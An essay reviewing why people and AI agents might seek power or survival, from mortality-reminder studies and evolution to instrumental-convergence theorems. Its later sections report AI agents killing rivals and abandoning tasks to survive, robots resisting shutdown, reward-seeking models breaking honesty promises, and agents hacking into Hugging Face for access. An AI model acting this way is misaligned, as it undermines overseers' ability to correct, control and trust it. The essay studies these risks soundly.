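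One could find out what the founder cares about by offering her a choice on her deathbed. She can believe the school will thrive, though it will close, or believe it will close, though it will thrive. If she wants only comfort, she should choose the comforting belief. Someone who chooses the thriving school has a goal that concerns the world after her death, and working towards it is as rational for her as working towards any other goal. This doesn't explain why anyone has such a goal.

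### Gifts to the future and names for iguanas

*The Egoism and Altruism of Intergenerational Behavior* (Wade-Benzoni and Tost, 2009) reviewed research on choices between one's own interests now and other people's interests later. People usually give less to those who will benefit later than to those who will benefit now. *It's only a matter of time* (Wade-Benzoni, Tost and colleagues, 2012) reported that people who were reminded of death gave more to those who would benefit later.

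The Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy* describes two experiments. In one, people read either about an airline passenger's death in a freak accident or a neutral story. They then entered a lottery for $1,000 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a charity that would help poor communities either now or in the future. Those who had read about the death gave more to the charity that would help in the future.

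According to a summary by MarketSmart, a fundraising company, people who weren't reminded of death gave an average of $258 to help others now and $100 to help them later. After a reminder, they gave $81 and $236. If the groups were the same size, average giving fell slightly, from $179 to about $159, so the reminder redirected giving without increasing it. These figures need some caution because the summary describes a writing task, with dental pain as the comparison, rather than a news story.

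In the other experiment, participants played a vice-president of an energy company who divided up a new source of cheap energy. Those reminded of death gave more to future users, and the closer they felt to those users, the more they gave. Wade-Benzoni calls such behaviour "a dramatic form of self-interest", since it lets people feel that part of them will continue. But giving more to people they felt close to could also come from ordinary concern for others.

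A later experiment provides weaker evidence of a similar effect. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*, asked 299 Americans whether the needs of the present generation or those of future generations should come first. Of those who had first written about death, 63.2% chose future generations, compared with 51.5% of those who had written about the dentist and 45.7% of those who had written about grocery shopping. Chance could explain the gap between the death and dentist groups (p = 0.10), so the experiment doesn't show that writing about death has a greater effect than writing about any other unpleasant topic.

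Another study tested whether belonging to a lasting group can replace other ways of living on after death. According to the British magazine The Psychologist, participants imagined joining an organisation for life that would either keep recruiting new members or die out with its current ones. After writing about death, those who imagined the dying organisation were more likely to give a personal possession to charity than those who imagined the lasting one. This is the expected result if people give things away to live on in some way, because members of a lasting group would have less need to do so. A simple wish to be kind before dying would not explain the difference.

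Creative work is another way to leave something behind. Sligte, Nijstad and De Dreu (2013), in *Leaving a legacy neutralizes negative effects of death anxiety on creativity*, expected thoughts of death to make people more conventional and so less creative, unless their work might last. *Symbolic Immortality* reports that participants who had thought about death invented more creative names for an iguana from a long-lived species than for one from a short-lived species. In a second experiment, the possibility of a legacy increased creativity only when participants believed that others valued creative names. This suggests that people want their lasting contributions to be appreciated.

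In a third experiment, people suggested ways to improve the environment. Their ideas were more original if they believed others would write essays based on them. Sligte and colleagues acknowledge that these people might have tried harder because they expected others to judge their ideas. The iguana experiments only partly avoid this problem, because a name that lasts longer also has a larger audience.

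Few researchers have studied the subject. Perach and Wisman (2019), in *Can Creativity Beat Death?*, found only 12 papers that tested the link between creativity and awareness of death. All these legacy experiments also share the weaknesses that made so many other death-reminder results fail to replicate. The gift experiment is especially worth repeating in a large preregistered study.

### Heirs, strangers and evolution

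Natural selection can favour caring about what happens after one's death, because relatives carry many of the same genes. A gene for helping relatives tends to spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's loss. Parents and children have a relatedness of one half, so a parent's sacrifice of 10 units must normally bring the child more than 20. As parents approach death, they have fewer other uses for their resources and lose less by giving them away, until even a small benefit to a child is enough. Our ancestors may have had little property to leave, but they could leave knowledge, allies and a good name that made neighbours kinder to their children.

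The economist Michael Hurd found in the 1980s that older Americans with children spent their wealth no more slowly than those without, which suggests that providing for children is not the main reason for bequests. Much of what people leave may therefore be accidental. Savings that someone kept in case they lived to 95 become an inheritance if they die at 80. Retired people who overestimate how long they will live will leave more of these accidental bequests, even if they don't want a legacy.

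People without children more often leave money to charity. A terror management theorist can argue that childless people seek symbolic immortality through charity instead of through descendants. But they also have fewer close relatives to provide for, and they have to leave their money to someone or something. An evolved concern for the future could also persist in people who have no descendants.

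*The Andrew Carnegie Effect* (Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni) found that people who reflected on the legacy they wanted to leave shifted wealth away from their families and towards causes that benefit society. This is harder to explain if people want a legacy mainly to help their relatives, because thinking about it should then have shifted wealth towards their families.

The wish could instead have grown out of the desire for prestige. People who give to their community's future gain respect while they are still alive, so selection could have favoured such giving without favouring concern for the distant future itself. This explanation fits the desire to be remembered well better than the desire to have an effect that nobody will trace back to its author. Group loyalty might explain some of the second desire. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*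 suggests that people tend to picture future generations as members of their own group, so a desire to help them may not extend to the descendants of outsiders. Someone who leaves an anonymous gift to people living in another country a century from now gains no respect and helps neither relatives nor group, and may simply care what happens to those people.

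## How much the theorems say about what real agents do

The theorems on power-seeking concern what would serve an agent's goals, which may differ from what the agent does. Almost anyone could use another million pounds, for example, but few people organise their lives around getting it. Predicting behaviour from the theorems also requires knowing what the agent would have to give up to gain power and what else it cares about.

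Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue enough power to permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that money would serve many of his goals. But he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to gain total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

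Thorstad adds that an agent would have to be utterly unconcerned with the consequences to disempower humanity for the sake of power. That is too strong, because an agent might care about the harm but value something else so much that the harm doesn't stop it. A developer who is fond of birds, for example, may still drain a marsh to build two thousand flats. Thorstad allows for this possibility elsewhere in the paper, where he calls it "rapid swamping".

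### Useful to have, costly to get

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. One could object that a more capable agent would gain power more easily. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know what the drawbacks are for an agent without knowing its desires. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of π might rather not take time off to acquire more computers. This answer works for time and effort, but less well for the risk of failure, which should fall as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

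To find out whether rationality alone favours power, Gallow imagines an agent with random desires. For every way the world could turn out, we draw a number for how much the agent would like it. The draws are independent, have the same average and are equally likely to fall above or below it. An agent making a single choice between two acts is then equally likely to prefer either, because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which numbers above the average fall the same distance below it and vice versa. If the original desires make the first act better, the mirror image makes the second act better.

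This argument fails if one of the acts leads to further choices, because the agent will then pick the best one available. Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues that agents with random goals tend to keep their options open.

Gallow denies that this amounts to seeking power or survival. In one of his examples, an agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, the agent has eleven possible plans, since it can stop before any of the rounds or play them all. Only one plan avoids every shot, so an agent equally likely to adopt any of them has a ten in eleven chance of playing at least once. The example is contrived, because risking death seldom brings further choices. But it shows that having more *possible* choices later is different from making sure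 of having them. Gallow also points out that getting rid of other people could leave an agent with fewer choices, since dealing with them requires many decisions.

Gallow finds two other tendencies. One is that, when there are at least three options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. An act with many possible results averages over things the agent likes and dislikes, so it tends to be middling, while an act with one sure result is more often the best option and also more often the worst. This tendency gives the agent no clear reason to seek power. Gallow notes that an agent that made itself more intelligent might leave more to chance, because it wouldn't know what it would choose afterwards.

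The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will take the first prize. If it keeps them, it gets the better of two outcomes instead of one fixed outcome, so this is the better choice two times in three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of shared instrumental goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to pursue any goal it still has, so instrumental rationality does not require it to keep its goals.

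### Comparing positions by the power they give

Some definitions make power trivially useful, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Gallow remarks that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if one can have them by giving up nothing. Tarsney replied to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier *What power seeking theorems do not show* by looking for definitions that would predict something about an agent's choices.

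In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At any point, the agent's plan for the rest of the tree gives each outcome a probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. A position in the tree gives the agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. For example, a second job offer gives a person more power because it adds the lotteries that could follow from taking that job.

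Tarsney then asks what we can predict about an agent's choices if we know nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The utilities are random, subject to three conditions. No outcome is more likely than another to receive a given utility, every range of utilities is possible, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. The table gives four definitions of a wider range and, for each, how such an agent would choose between a position with more power and one with less.

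| What makes position A more powerful than position B | Chance that a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Greater than the chance of choosing B |
| A's range extends beyond B's in every direction | Certain (probability 1) |
| As in the first row, but only after swapping the labels of some outcomes | At least equal to the chance of choosing B |
| As in the second row, but only after swapping the labels of some outcomes | Greater than the chance of choosing B |

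The definition in the second row gives the best answer to the joke about candles. Someone with no use for candles might accept them as a gift but wouldn't pay for them. But if a position expands what an agent can do in every respect, the agent can do better there whatever it wants, so it would run at least a small risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this because they help with almost any task. But he acknowledges that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one position rarely offers everything another does.

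### Two options that no one can rank in advance

An example based on Tarsney's proof shows how such trade-offs limit prediction. A health board will build a hospital at one of three sites, and the chair can choose between two procedures. Under the first, she vetoes one site and a coin toss decides between the others. Under the second, a clerk puts one ticket for each site into a hat, the chair adds two more for one site of her choice, and the clerk draws one of the five. Her favourite then has a 60% chance, and each of the others 20%.

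If she values her favourite site at 1 and her least favourite at 0, the better procedure for her depends on how much she values the site in between.

| Value of the middle site | Expected value with a veto | Expected value with extra tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A chair who would be happy with either of two sites wants the veto, because it protects her from the third, while a chair who cares about only one site wants the extra tickets. If we don't know whether chairs tend to be easy or hard to please, we can't say which procedure they are more likely to choose.

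A better measure of power would not solve this problem. Tarsney considers a measure that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. By that measure, the veto scores 0.69 and the tickets score 0.65. Yet if each chair cared about only one site, they would all choose the tickets. Tarsney proves that no measure that ranks every pair of positions can predict which one an agent is more likely to choose, unless we know more about how the agent's goals arise. For instance, if each chair's values for the three sites were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, we could calculate that two thirds would choose the veto.

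An agent's choice is easier to predict if one option offers near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Suppose a new procedure gives the chair's favourite site a 90% chance and each of the others 5%. She should prefer it to the veto unless she values the middle site at more than 0.89. With chances of 99% and 0.5%, the cut-off rises to 0.99. Under the same assumption about the chairs' values, 89% of them would give up the veto for the first procedure and 99% for the second, compared with only a third for the extra tickets.

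The disagreement returns when an attempt to gain power can fail. Suppose the chair already has a veto but could try to take the whole decision away from the board. If she fails, the board will choose the site she likes least. If she cares about only one site, she should try whenever she has a better than even chance of success. If she would be happy with two of the sites, she should never try, since the veto already gets her what she wants. Tarsney concludes that in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life, the general usefulness of power may be of little help in predicting what agents will do.

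As Tarsney defines power, one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. He gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each so meek that they would go along with anything another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. People have to take power from one another only if they want different things and won't give way.

### Where goals come from

The share of possible goals that favour power indicates how likely a real agent is to seek it only if the agent's goals arise in a way that resembles a random draw. Thorstad uses an example to show how arbitrary the count can be. Suppose an agent has ten lasting outcomes to choose from, one of which is being switched off, and each is equally likely to be the best for it. The agent should then choose to be switched off 10% of the time. Now replace the off state with Dreamland, a set of 99 harmless states, such as counting sheep,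 from which the agent can never return. By the same reasoning, the agent should enter Dreamland 92% of the time.

If that conclusion were right, designers could make agents safe by offering them a large enough Dreamland. Thorstad finds plausible the objection that an intelligent agent would see that those states are much alike and value them similarly, but this means we can't predict behaviour by counting states without knowing which differences matter to the agent. The same difficulty arises for people. For example, describing retirement as thousands of different afternoons instead of a single outcome doesn't make anyone more likely to retire.

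Thorstad also argues that counting the ways to swap an agent's rewards doesn't show which rewards the agent is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him prefer robbery, and he could make the same swap with many other crimes. But his upbringing and his ability to learn right from wrong made some values far more likely than others, so he didn't become someone who helps old ladies by chance.

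In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) accepted much of this criticism of his own work. He wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems, and called his two main papers on the subject "irrelevant counting arguments". He objects to how people use the theorems, not to the proofs.

One of Turner's reservations is that the theorems treat the reward function as what the agent wants, whereas in the training of a neural network, reward is a number that determines how strongly the training algorithm adjusts the network after each action. A trained network need not want a high reward, just as a child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may come to love music rather than praise. Knowing which actions would maximise a reward function may therefore tell us little about what the trained network will do. Turner still thinks the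 theorems could apply to the goals a system actually uses to plan.

He also doubts that we can predict which goals training will produce by counting the possible ones. He quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a network trained to add four-digit numbers from a set of examples. Such networks learn to add, even though almost all the functions that fit the examples perfectly would get most other sums wrong. If we relied on counting those functions, we would wrongly expect the network to fail on new sums. Training favours some solutions over others, and we cannot tell which from the number of possible solutions.

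This is strong evidence against predicting goals by counting them, but it does not show that training produces harmless goals. It also does not refute the conditional result that an agent would seek power if it planned well and had goals that power would serve well enough to outweigh the drawbacks of seeking it. Turner limited his criticism to systems that nobody deliberately trains to pursue goals, and he worried about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects.

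Natural selection favoured some human goals, and families and cultures encourage others, so human goals aren't a random draw either. A count of all possible goals is therefore poor evidence about why people in general want power.

### Why people hold back

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that anybody with such a ring would behave as badly, because people act justly only when they cannot get away with injustice. Thorstad implies the opposite in his remark about the bank, where he says he would refuse even if nobody could catch him.

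The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's framework, from an essay on when AI systems would try to take power, is compatible with both explanations. In it, an agent tries to take power only if it can make plans and carry them out, cares about results far enough in the future for power to be useful, and considers the option at all. Many employees, for example, have never thought about embezzling from their company, although most would reject the idea if they did.

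For an agent that meets these conditions, Carlsmith compares its best way of seizing power with its best alternative. The choice depends on how satisfied the agent is with the alternative, how much it wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it would dislike failing. He describes an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to live under a false name in another country.

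Suppose success would leave her 50 points better off than keeping her job, getting caught would leave her 80 points worse off, and lying and stealing would subtract another 10 points either way. At even odds, she would lose 25 points on average by trying. Trying is worthwhile only if her chance of success is above 69%. If she didn't mind the dishonesty, the threshold would be 62%. If the dishonesty subtracted 50 points or more, she should refuse however good her chances were.

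Theft can therefore happen when security and scruples are both weak, and strengthening either can prevent it. Carlsmith observes that societies try to make crime unlikely to succeed and also teach children that it is wrong. He adds that we don't require people to be trustworthy with unlimited power, and asks who would deserve such trust. So we can learn little from most people's good behaviour about how they would act if nobody could stop them.

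King Leopold II reigned in Belgium under a constitution, alongside an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, with no parliament to answer to there. His agents forced people to collect rubber by taking hostages, burning villages and killing, and a very large number of Congolese people died. Because the same man ruled both countries, a difference in personality can't explain why he ruled them so differently. But he may also have cared much less about Africans than about Belgians, in which case a lack of concern mattered as well as a lack of checks.

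The Roman emperor Diocletian also gave up immense power. He abdicated in 305, after about twenty years on the throne, and retired to a palace on the Adriatic coast. According to a later Roman account, when others urged him to return to power, he said they would not ask if they could see the vegetables he had planted. He had been seriously ill, so he may have abdicated partly for practical reasons, but his answer suggests what Carlsmith would call high satisfaction with the alternative.

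People who become dictators have usually wanted power more than others did and been more willing to hurt people to get it, so their conduct probably exaggerates what an average person would do in their place. Holding on to office also doesn't show that they love it. A dictator who is tired of ruling may stay because he could face prison or death if he stepped down.

Laboratory games avoid the problem of selection because researchers can offer power to ordinary people. In the six-country experiment on power over strangers' earnings, most participants would not pay for that power, although the choice was private and nobody could punish them for it. That counts against Glaucon's view that only fear of the consequences restrains people. But only pennies were at stake, and the same people might care a great deal about controlling an army.

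Local government would be a more realistic test. A country could choose by lottery which mayors to audit, and tell them the result at the start of their terms. If the mayors who expected no audit took much more money and authority than the others, that would suggest the threat of exposure restrains mayors. If the two groups behaved alike, any restraint they showed would more likely come from their values or the rewards of honest office.

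Many people could gain from more power, but their scruples, their satisfaction with their lives or the risk of failure keep them from seeking it. This weakens the inference that people will pursue power because it is useful. To explain why a particular person pursues great power, we need to know more than that it would be useful to him. He may have a project that requires it, worry less than others about whom he hurts, or want power for its own sake.

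These explanations would matter less to an agent that could take near-absolute power easily and by many routes. Carlsmith points out that such an agent would not have to worry about failure and could probably find a route that its scruples allowed. It would only need to prefer the result to its best alternative. No human has been in that position. Even Diocletian depended on soldiers who could have killed him, so the history of powerful people is a poor guide to how anyone would behave without that danger.

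## What each answer would imply for artificial agents

In September 2019, LeCun and Zador argued in Scientific American that artificial intelligence never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. Russell replied in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that a robot sent to fetch coffee would not need this instinct to disable anyone who might switch it off.

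LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had brought the coffee, so its owner could then turn it off. This is true of a robot that has to fetch only one cup, but the owner is more likely to want to stop it before it finishes, for instance because it is about to run over the cat. Many useful jobs also have no end, and a robot that brings coffee every morning would still have a reason to protect itself after each delivery.

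LeCun argued more broadly that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He compared this to building a car without brakes. He said designers could penalise bad behaviour and add new penalties as problems appeared, much as societies do with laws. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this example supported his own side, because a capable company had given a powerful system the wrong goal and was lucky that it could still change the goal.

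Zador objected that killing people would be a risky plan for any robot that was not all-powerful, since humans would retaliate. He added that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to stay on, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wanted to avoid robots that nobody could switch off. Zador's objection counts against the claim that machines would kill people, but a robot that shields its off switch is still seeking power.

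The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also took part, thought the dispute was mainly about whether designers could match a machine's goals closely enough to human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio also worried that somebody greedy for power might release a dangerous system, in which case the relevant motive would be that person's rather than the machine's.

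### What follows from each explanation

If people seek power because they fear death, a system without that fear lacks their motive. But fear of death also restrains people. A general may abandon a coup because troops loyal to the government could shoot him. The threat of being switched off would deter a machine without this fear only if shutdown would harm its goals, so threats might deter it less than they deter a human.

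If power-seeking comes from instrumental reasoning, a machine without biology could still seek power if it carries out plans in which gaining power helps more than it hinders. Tarsney observes that language models are not very agentic on their own, but that people can build them into larger systems in which a user supplies an objective, the model develops a plan, and software carries it out. Power could therefore be of little use to a model answering one tax question, but much more useful to the same model running an accountancy firm for a year.

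If natural selection gave humans their liking for rank, machines would not inherit it, but their training might select for something similar. A developer who made thousands of agents compete for scarce resources and kept the winners would partly recreate the conditions in which animals came to like dominance, while one who trained a system to find tumours in X-rays would not.

Language models could also acquire human motives by imitation, whatever caused those motives in humans. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in a large amount of text, most of it written by people. Some of the people and characters in that text fear death or want to be famous, so a model can learn to write like them.

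### Copying human motives

Models can closely copy the habits in their training text. In the games studied in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a familiar tool usually works, but the player sometimes has to switch to another. After training on text alone, models chose each option about as often as it appeared in that text. Those that had seen enough examples were off by less than two percentage points on average. Ambition is far more varied than a choice of tools, but the result suggests a model might at first express it about as often as people do in similar passages.

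Behaviour in simulated worlds may come from this kind of copying. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each controlled agents on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and died if it ran out. The instructions described the surroundings and the possible actions but didn't give survival as a goal. Some agents still killed others for resources when food was scarce. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, many gave up to avoid dying, and compliance fell from 100% to 33%.

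The treasure result is hard to explain as instrumental reasoning about the assigned task, because an agent that turns back does not get the treasure either. Imitation explains it more easily. Characters in stories avoid poison, and video game players usually keep their energy above zero, so the models may have treated survival as the goal. A researcher could test this by giving the same rules neutral names, so that agents "leave the list" when their "blue" runs out. If the agents then stopped avoiding the poison, the familiar words would explain more of their behaviour than any general wish to continue.

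A language model's response to the standard death reminder from terror management research would be hard to interpret. The model was probably trained on many reports of people defending their worldview after such a reminder, so it could reproduce the effect without sharing the cause. The failed replications would help with interpretation, because a model that showed the large effect reported in the early studies would be behaving more like the participants described in psychology papers than like the people tested in Many Labs 4.

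Developers can try to discourage such copying. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks a model thinking about memory or continuity to explore what these mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that its case must mirror a human's. This is sensible because the end of a conversation, the retirement of a model and the deletion of its files are different events, and none is quite like a human death. But the constitution describes what Anthropic wants from its models, and they may not behave that way.

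Imitation is also only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the tool games, this closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the imitating model and the best possible policy. The models switched tools more often when it increased the reward and less often when it didn't. But when successful switches were rare during training, reinforcement learning strengthened the familiar habit and worsened the model's performance.

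A motive that an agent copied from humans could fade if the agent often found during training that something else worked better, or grow stronger if it rarely did. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect what the training amplifies.

### Training as a kind of selection

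The comparison with natural selection can be made exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start with all the answers that a model might give. Each answer has a score *s* for some trait, such as flattery, and a factor ω by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

change in average trait = covariance of ω and *s*

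The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. Its second term covers cases where the trait itself changes between generations, but that term is zero for any trait that one can read directly from an answer.

Suppose a model asks for access to extra computers in 20% of its answers. The grader ignores these requests, but the answers that contain them happen to be better in other ways, so a training step makes each of those answers 10% more likely. The share of answers with a request rises to 22%. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

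To test the equation, researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included another person's suggested answer, but the model was rewarded only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost all of them in a test where every suggestion was wrong. The equation closely matched this change in the model's behavior.

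With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as likely to be right as a random guess, so following it was a useful means to a correct answer. The habit then carried over to questions where it was harmful. This does not show that agreement had become a goal, because nothing in the test indicated that the suggestions were now unreliable. Following them may still have been only a means to a correct answer.

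Developers can forecast some of these changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much better than the alternatives it scored under the reward. It put these two measurements into an equation from population genetics, with one constant fitted to a single training run. The equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

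Suppose each training step raises the odds of a behaviour by 1%. The table shows how long the behaviour would take to appear in half of all answers. The arithmetic is the same as for an inherited desire for rank whose carriers have 1% more descendants.

| Share of answers at the start | Steps to reach half, odds rising 1% a step | Steps to reach half, odds rising 2% a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 221 | 111 |
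| 1 in 100 | 462 | 232 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 926 | 465 |

In a long training run, how much the reward favours a behaviour can matter more than how often the model copied it from human text, because a behaviour that starts out a hundred times rarer takes only about twice as long to spread. But training can't amplify a behaviour that never appears in the model's answers.

Developers can also select for the opposite of power-seeking. According to Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction) improved behaviour well beyond the situations used in training. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B. The training also made that model more resistant to prompts telling it to adopt a bad character. The effects were much weaker on other models, perhaps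 because the training examples were not good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

Selection continues after training because companies keep some versions of a model and withdraw others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats all running copies of a model, or its successive versions, as a lineage that grows or shrinks depending on how its members behave. All copies face the same situation at the same time, and it is uncertain which of two objectives will be rewarded.

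Suppose developers make each new generation of an AI agent only from copies that acted in the rewarded way. Taking extra resources is rewarded in nine generations out of ten, and in the other one, developers withdraw every copy that did so. A lineage whose members always took extra resources would die out in the first crackdown, and one whose members never did would usually die out even sooner. The fastest-growing lineage would be one whose members took them nine times in ten. Occasional crackdowns would therefore make the behaviour less common without eliminating it, and it could persist even if no copy cared about its own survival.

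### When a means becomes a motive

If power or approval regularly helps a model score well, training might lead the model to pursue it more generally, rather than only as a means to a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. Such a tendency is hard to detect during training because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to please the grader behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intended.

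To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task.

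They applied this method to early and late versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. These versions had not gone through safety training, so they do not show how the finished product would behave. The grader's influence also tended to increase in choices about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become more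 suggestible.

The experiment also limits how much imitation can explain. The documents described what each authority preferred but never how AI models behaved, so they gave the copies no example to follow. The model had presumably read plenty about students who try to please examiners, but that was before the run began, so it does not easily explain why the tendency grew during the run.

A model could seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals or gaining influence later. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not distinguish the two. Researchers could adapt the test for the clerk who wants a promotion by teaching a model that a grader's scores no longer affect its training or anything else. If the model still did what the grader liked, approval would look more like a final goal.

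The finding does not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Training pipelines differ in many ways, so reinforcement learning may produce this tendency only under some conditions.

One of those conditions may be variety in the training environments. The toy model in *Physics of RL* compares two ways a system can succeed in an environment: it can learn a skill specific to that environment, or it can reason about what will earn reward and act accordingly. With 200 environments, a specific skill may improve only in the one where it is useful, while practice at reasoning about reward could carry over to all the others. If that reasoning carries over well and tends to give better results, adding environments can eventually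 make it dominant, even if it was very rare at first.

The model assumes that getting better at local skills does not improve reasoning about reward, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. One reader objected that it leaves out the effort of learning each skill, and another objected that drives specific to one situation might make the best strategies easier to find. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework and tests it on several models and training methods. Like the model, the framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

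*Physics of RL* notes that the same reasoning could apply to instrumental power-seeking. A habit of acquiring power might spread in varied training, as a desire for whatever one's neighbours respect could have spread among humans. Both the instrumental and evolutionary explanations could then be right, as they could for people. But the habit would spread only if more power improved scores. If every task comes with fixed tools and a fixed time limit, a model gains nothing by looking for more.

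AI agents have already acquired access that nobody gave them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the pursuit of high scores. He argues that training had surely never rewarded hacking into the company, so the agents must have generalised from a broader tendency to seek reward. In his view, systems like this behave well under competent oversight and badly when they predict that graders are absent or flawed. If he is right, the agents sought access as a means to high scores, and explaining the break-in does not require a fear of death or a liking for rank.

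A built-in drive does not always lead an agent to seek power, though. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with agents that earned reward for keeping artificial needs satisfied. The agents learned to repeat an easy action that reset those needs and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned more reward. A machine with a drive for approval might similarly settle for an easy source of praise. But if it planned further ahead, it might seek power to stop anyone from taking that source away.

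Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to study power-seeking directly. They would teach one copy of a model that controlling extra accounts and computers helps with a certain kind of task, and another that it makes no difference. A model that sought power only as a means should acquire these resources only if it had been taught that they help. If both copies acquired them, the model might have developed a general preference for power or be imitating ambitious people. Having each copy play a modest clerk and then an ambitious founder would help distinguish these explanations, because imitation should depend heavily on the role.

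### Whether the power would be familiar

Most warnings about power-seeking machines concern kinds of power that humans recognise, such as money, computers and political influence. Maomei Wang argues in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) that these warnings assume machines will have world models (internal representations of how the world works) like ours. Without that assumption, Wang says, it is unclear whether very capable machines would seek these kinds of power, or any familiar kind. This weakens the argument that they would cause a catastrophe, but they might also find kinds of power that nobody has thought to guard.

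This objection does not refute the general instrumental argument, because that argument's definition of power does not mention money or computers. But the objection does make it much harder to say which resources a particular machine would want. The objection is weaker for language models, since they learn about the world largely from human descriptions of it. At Hugging Face, the agents sought access to computer systems, which a human intruder would also have wanted.

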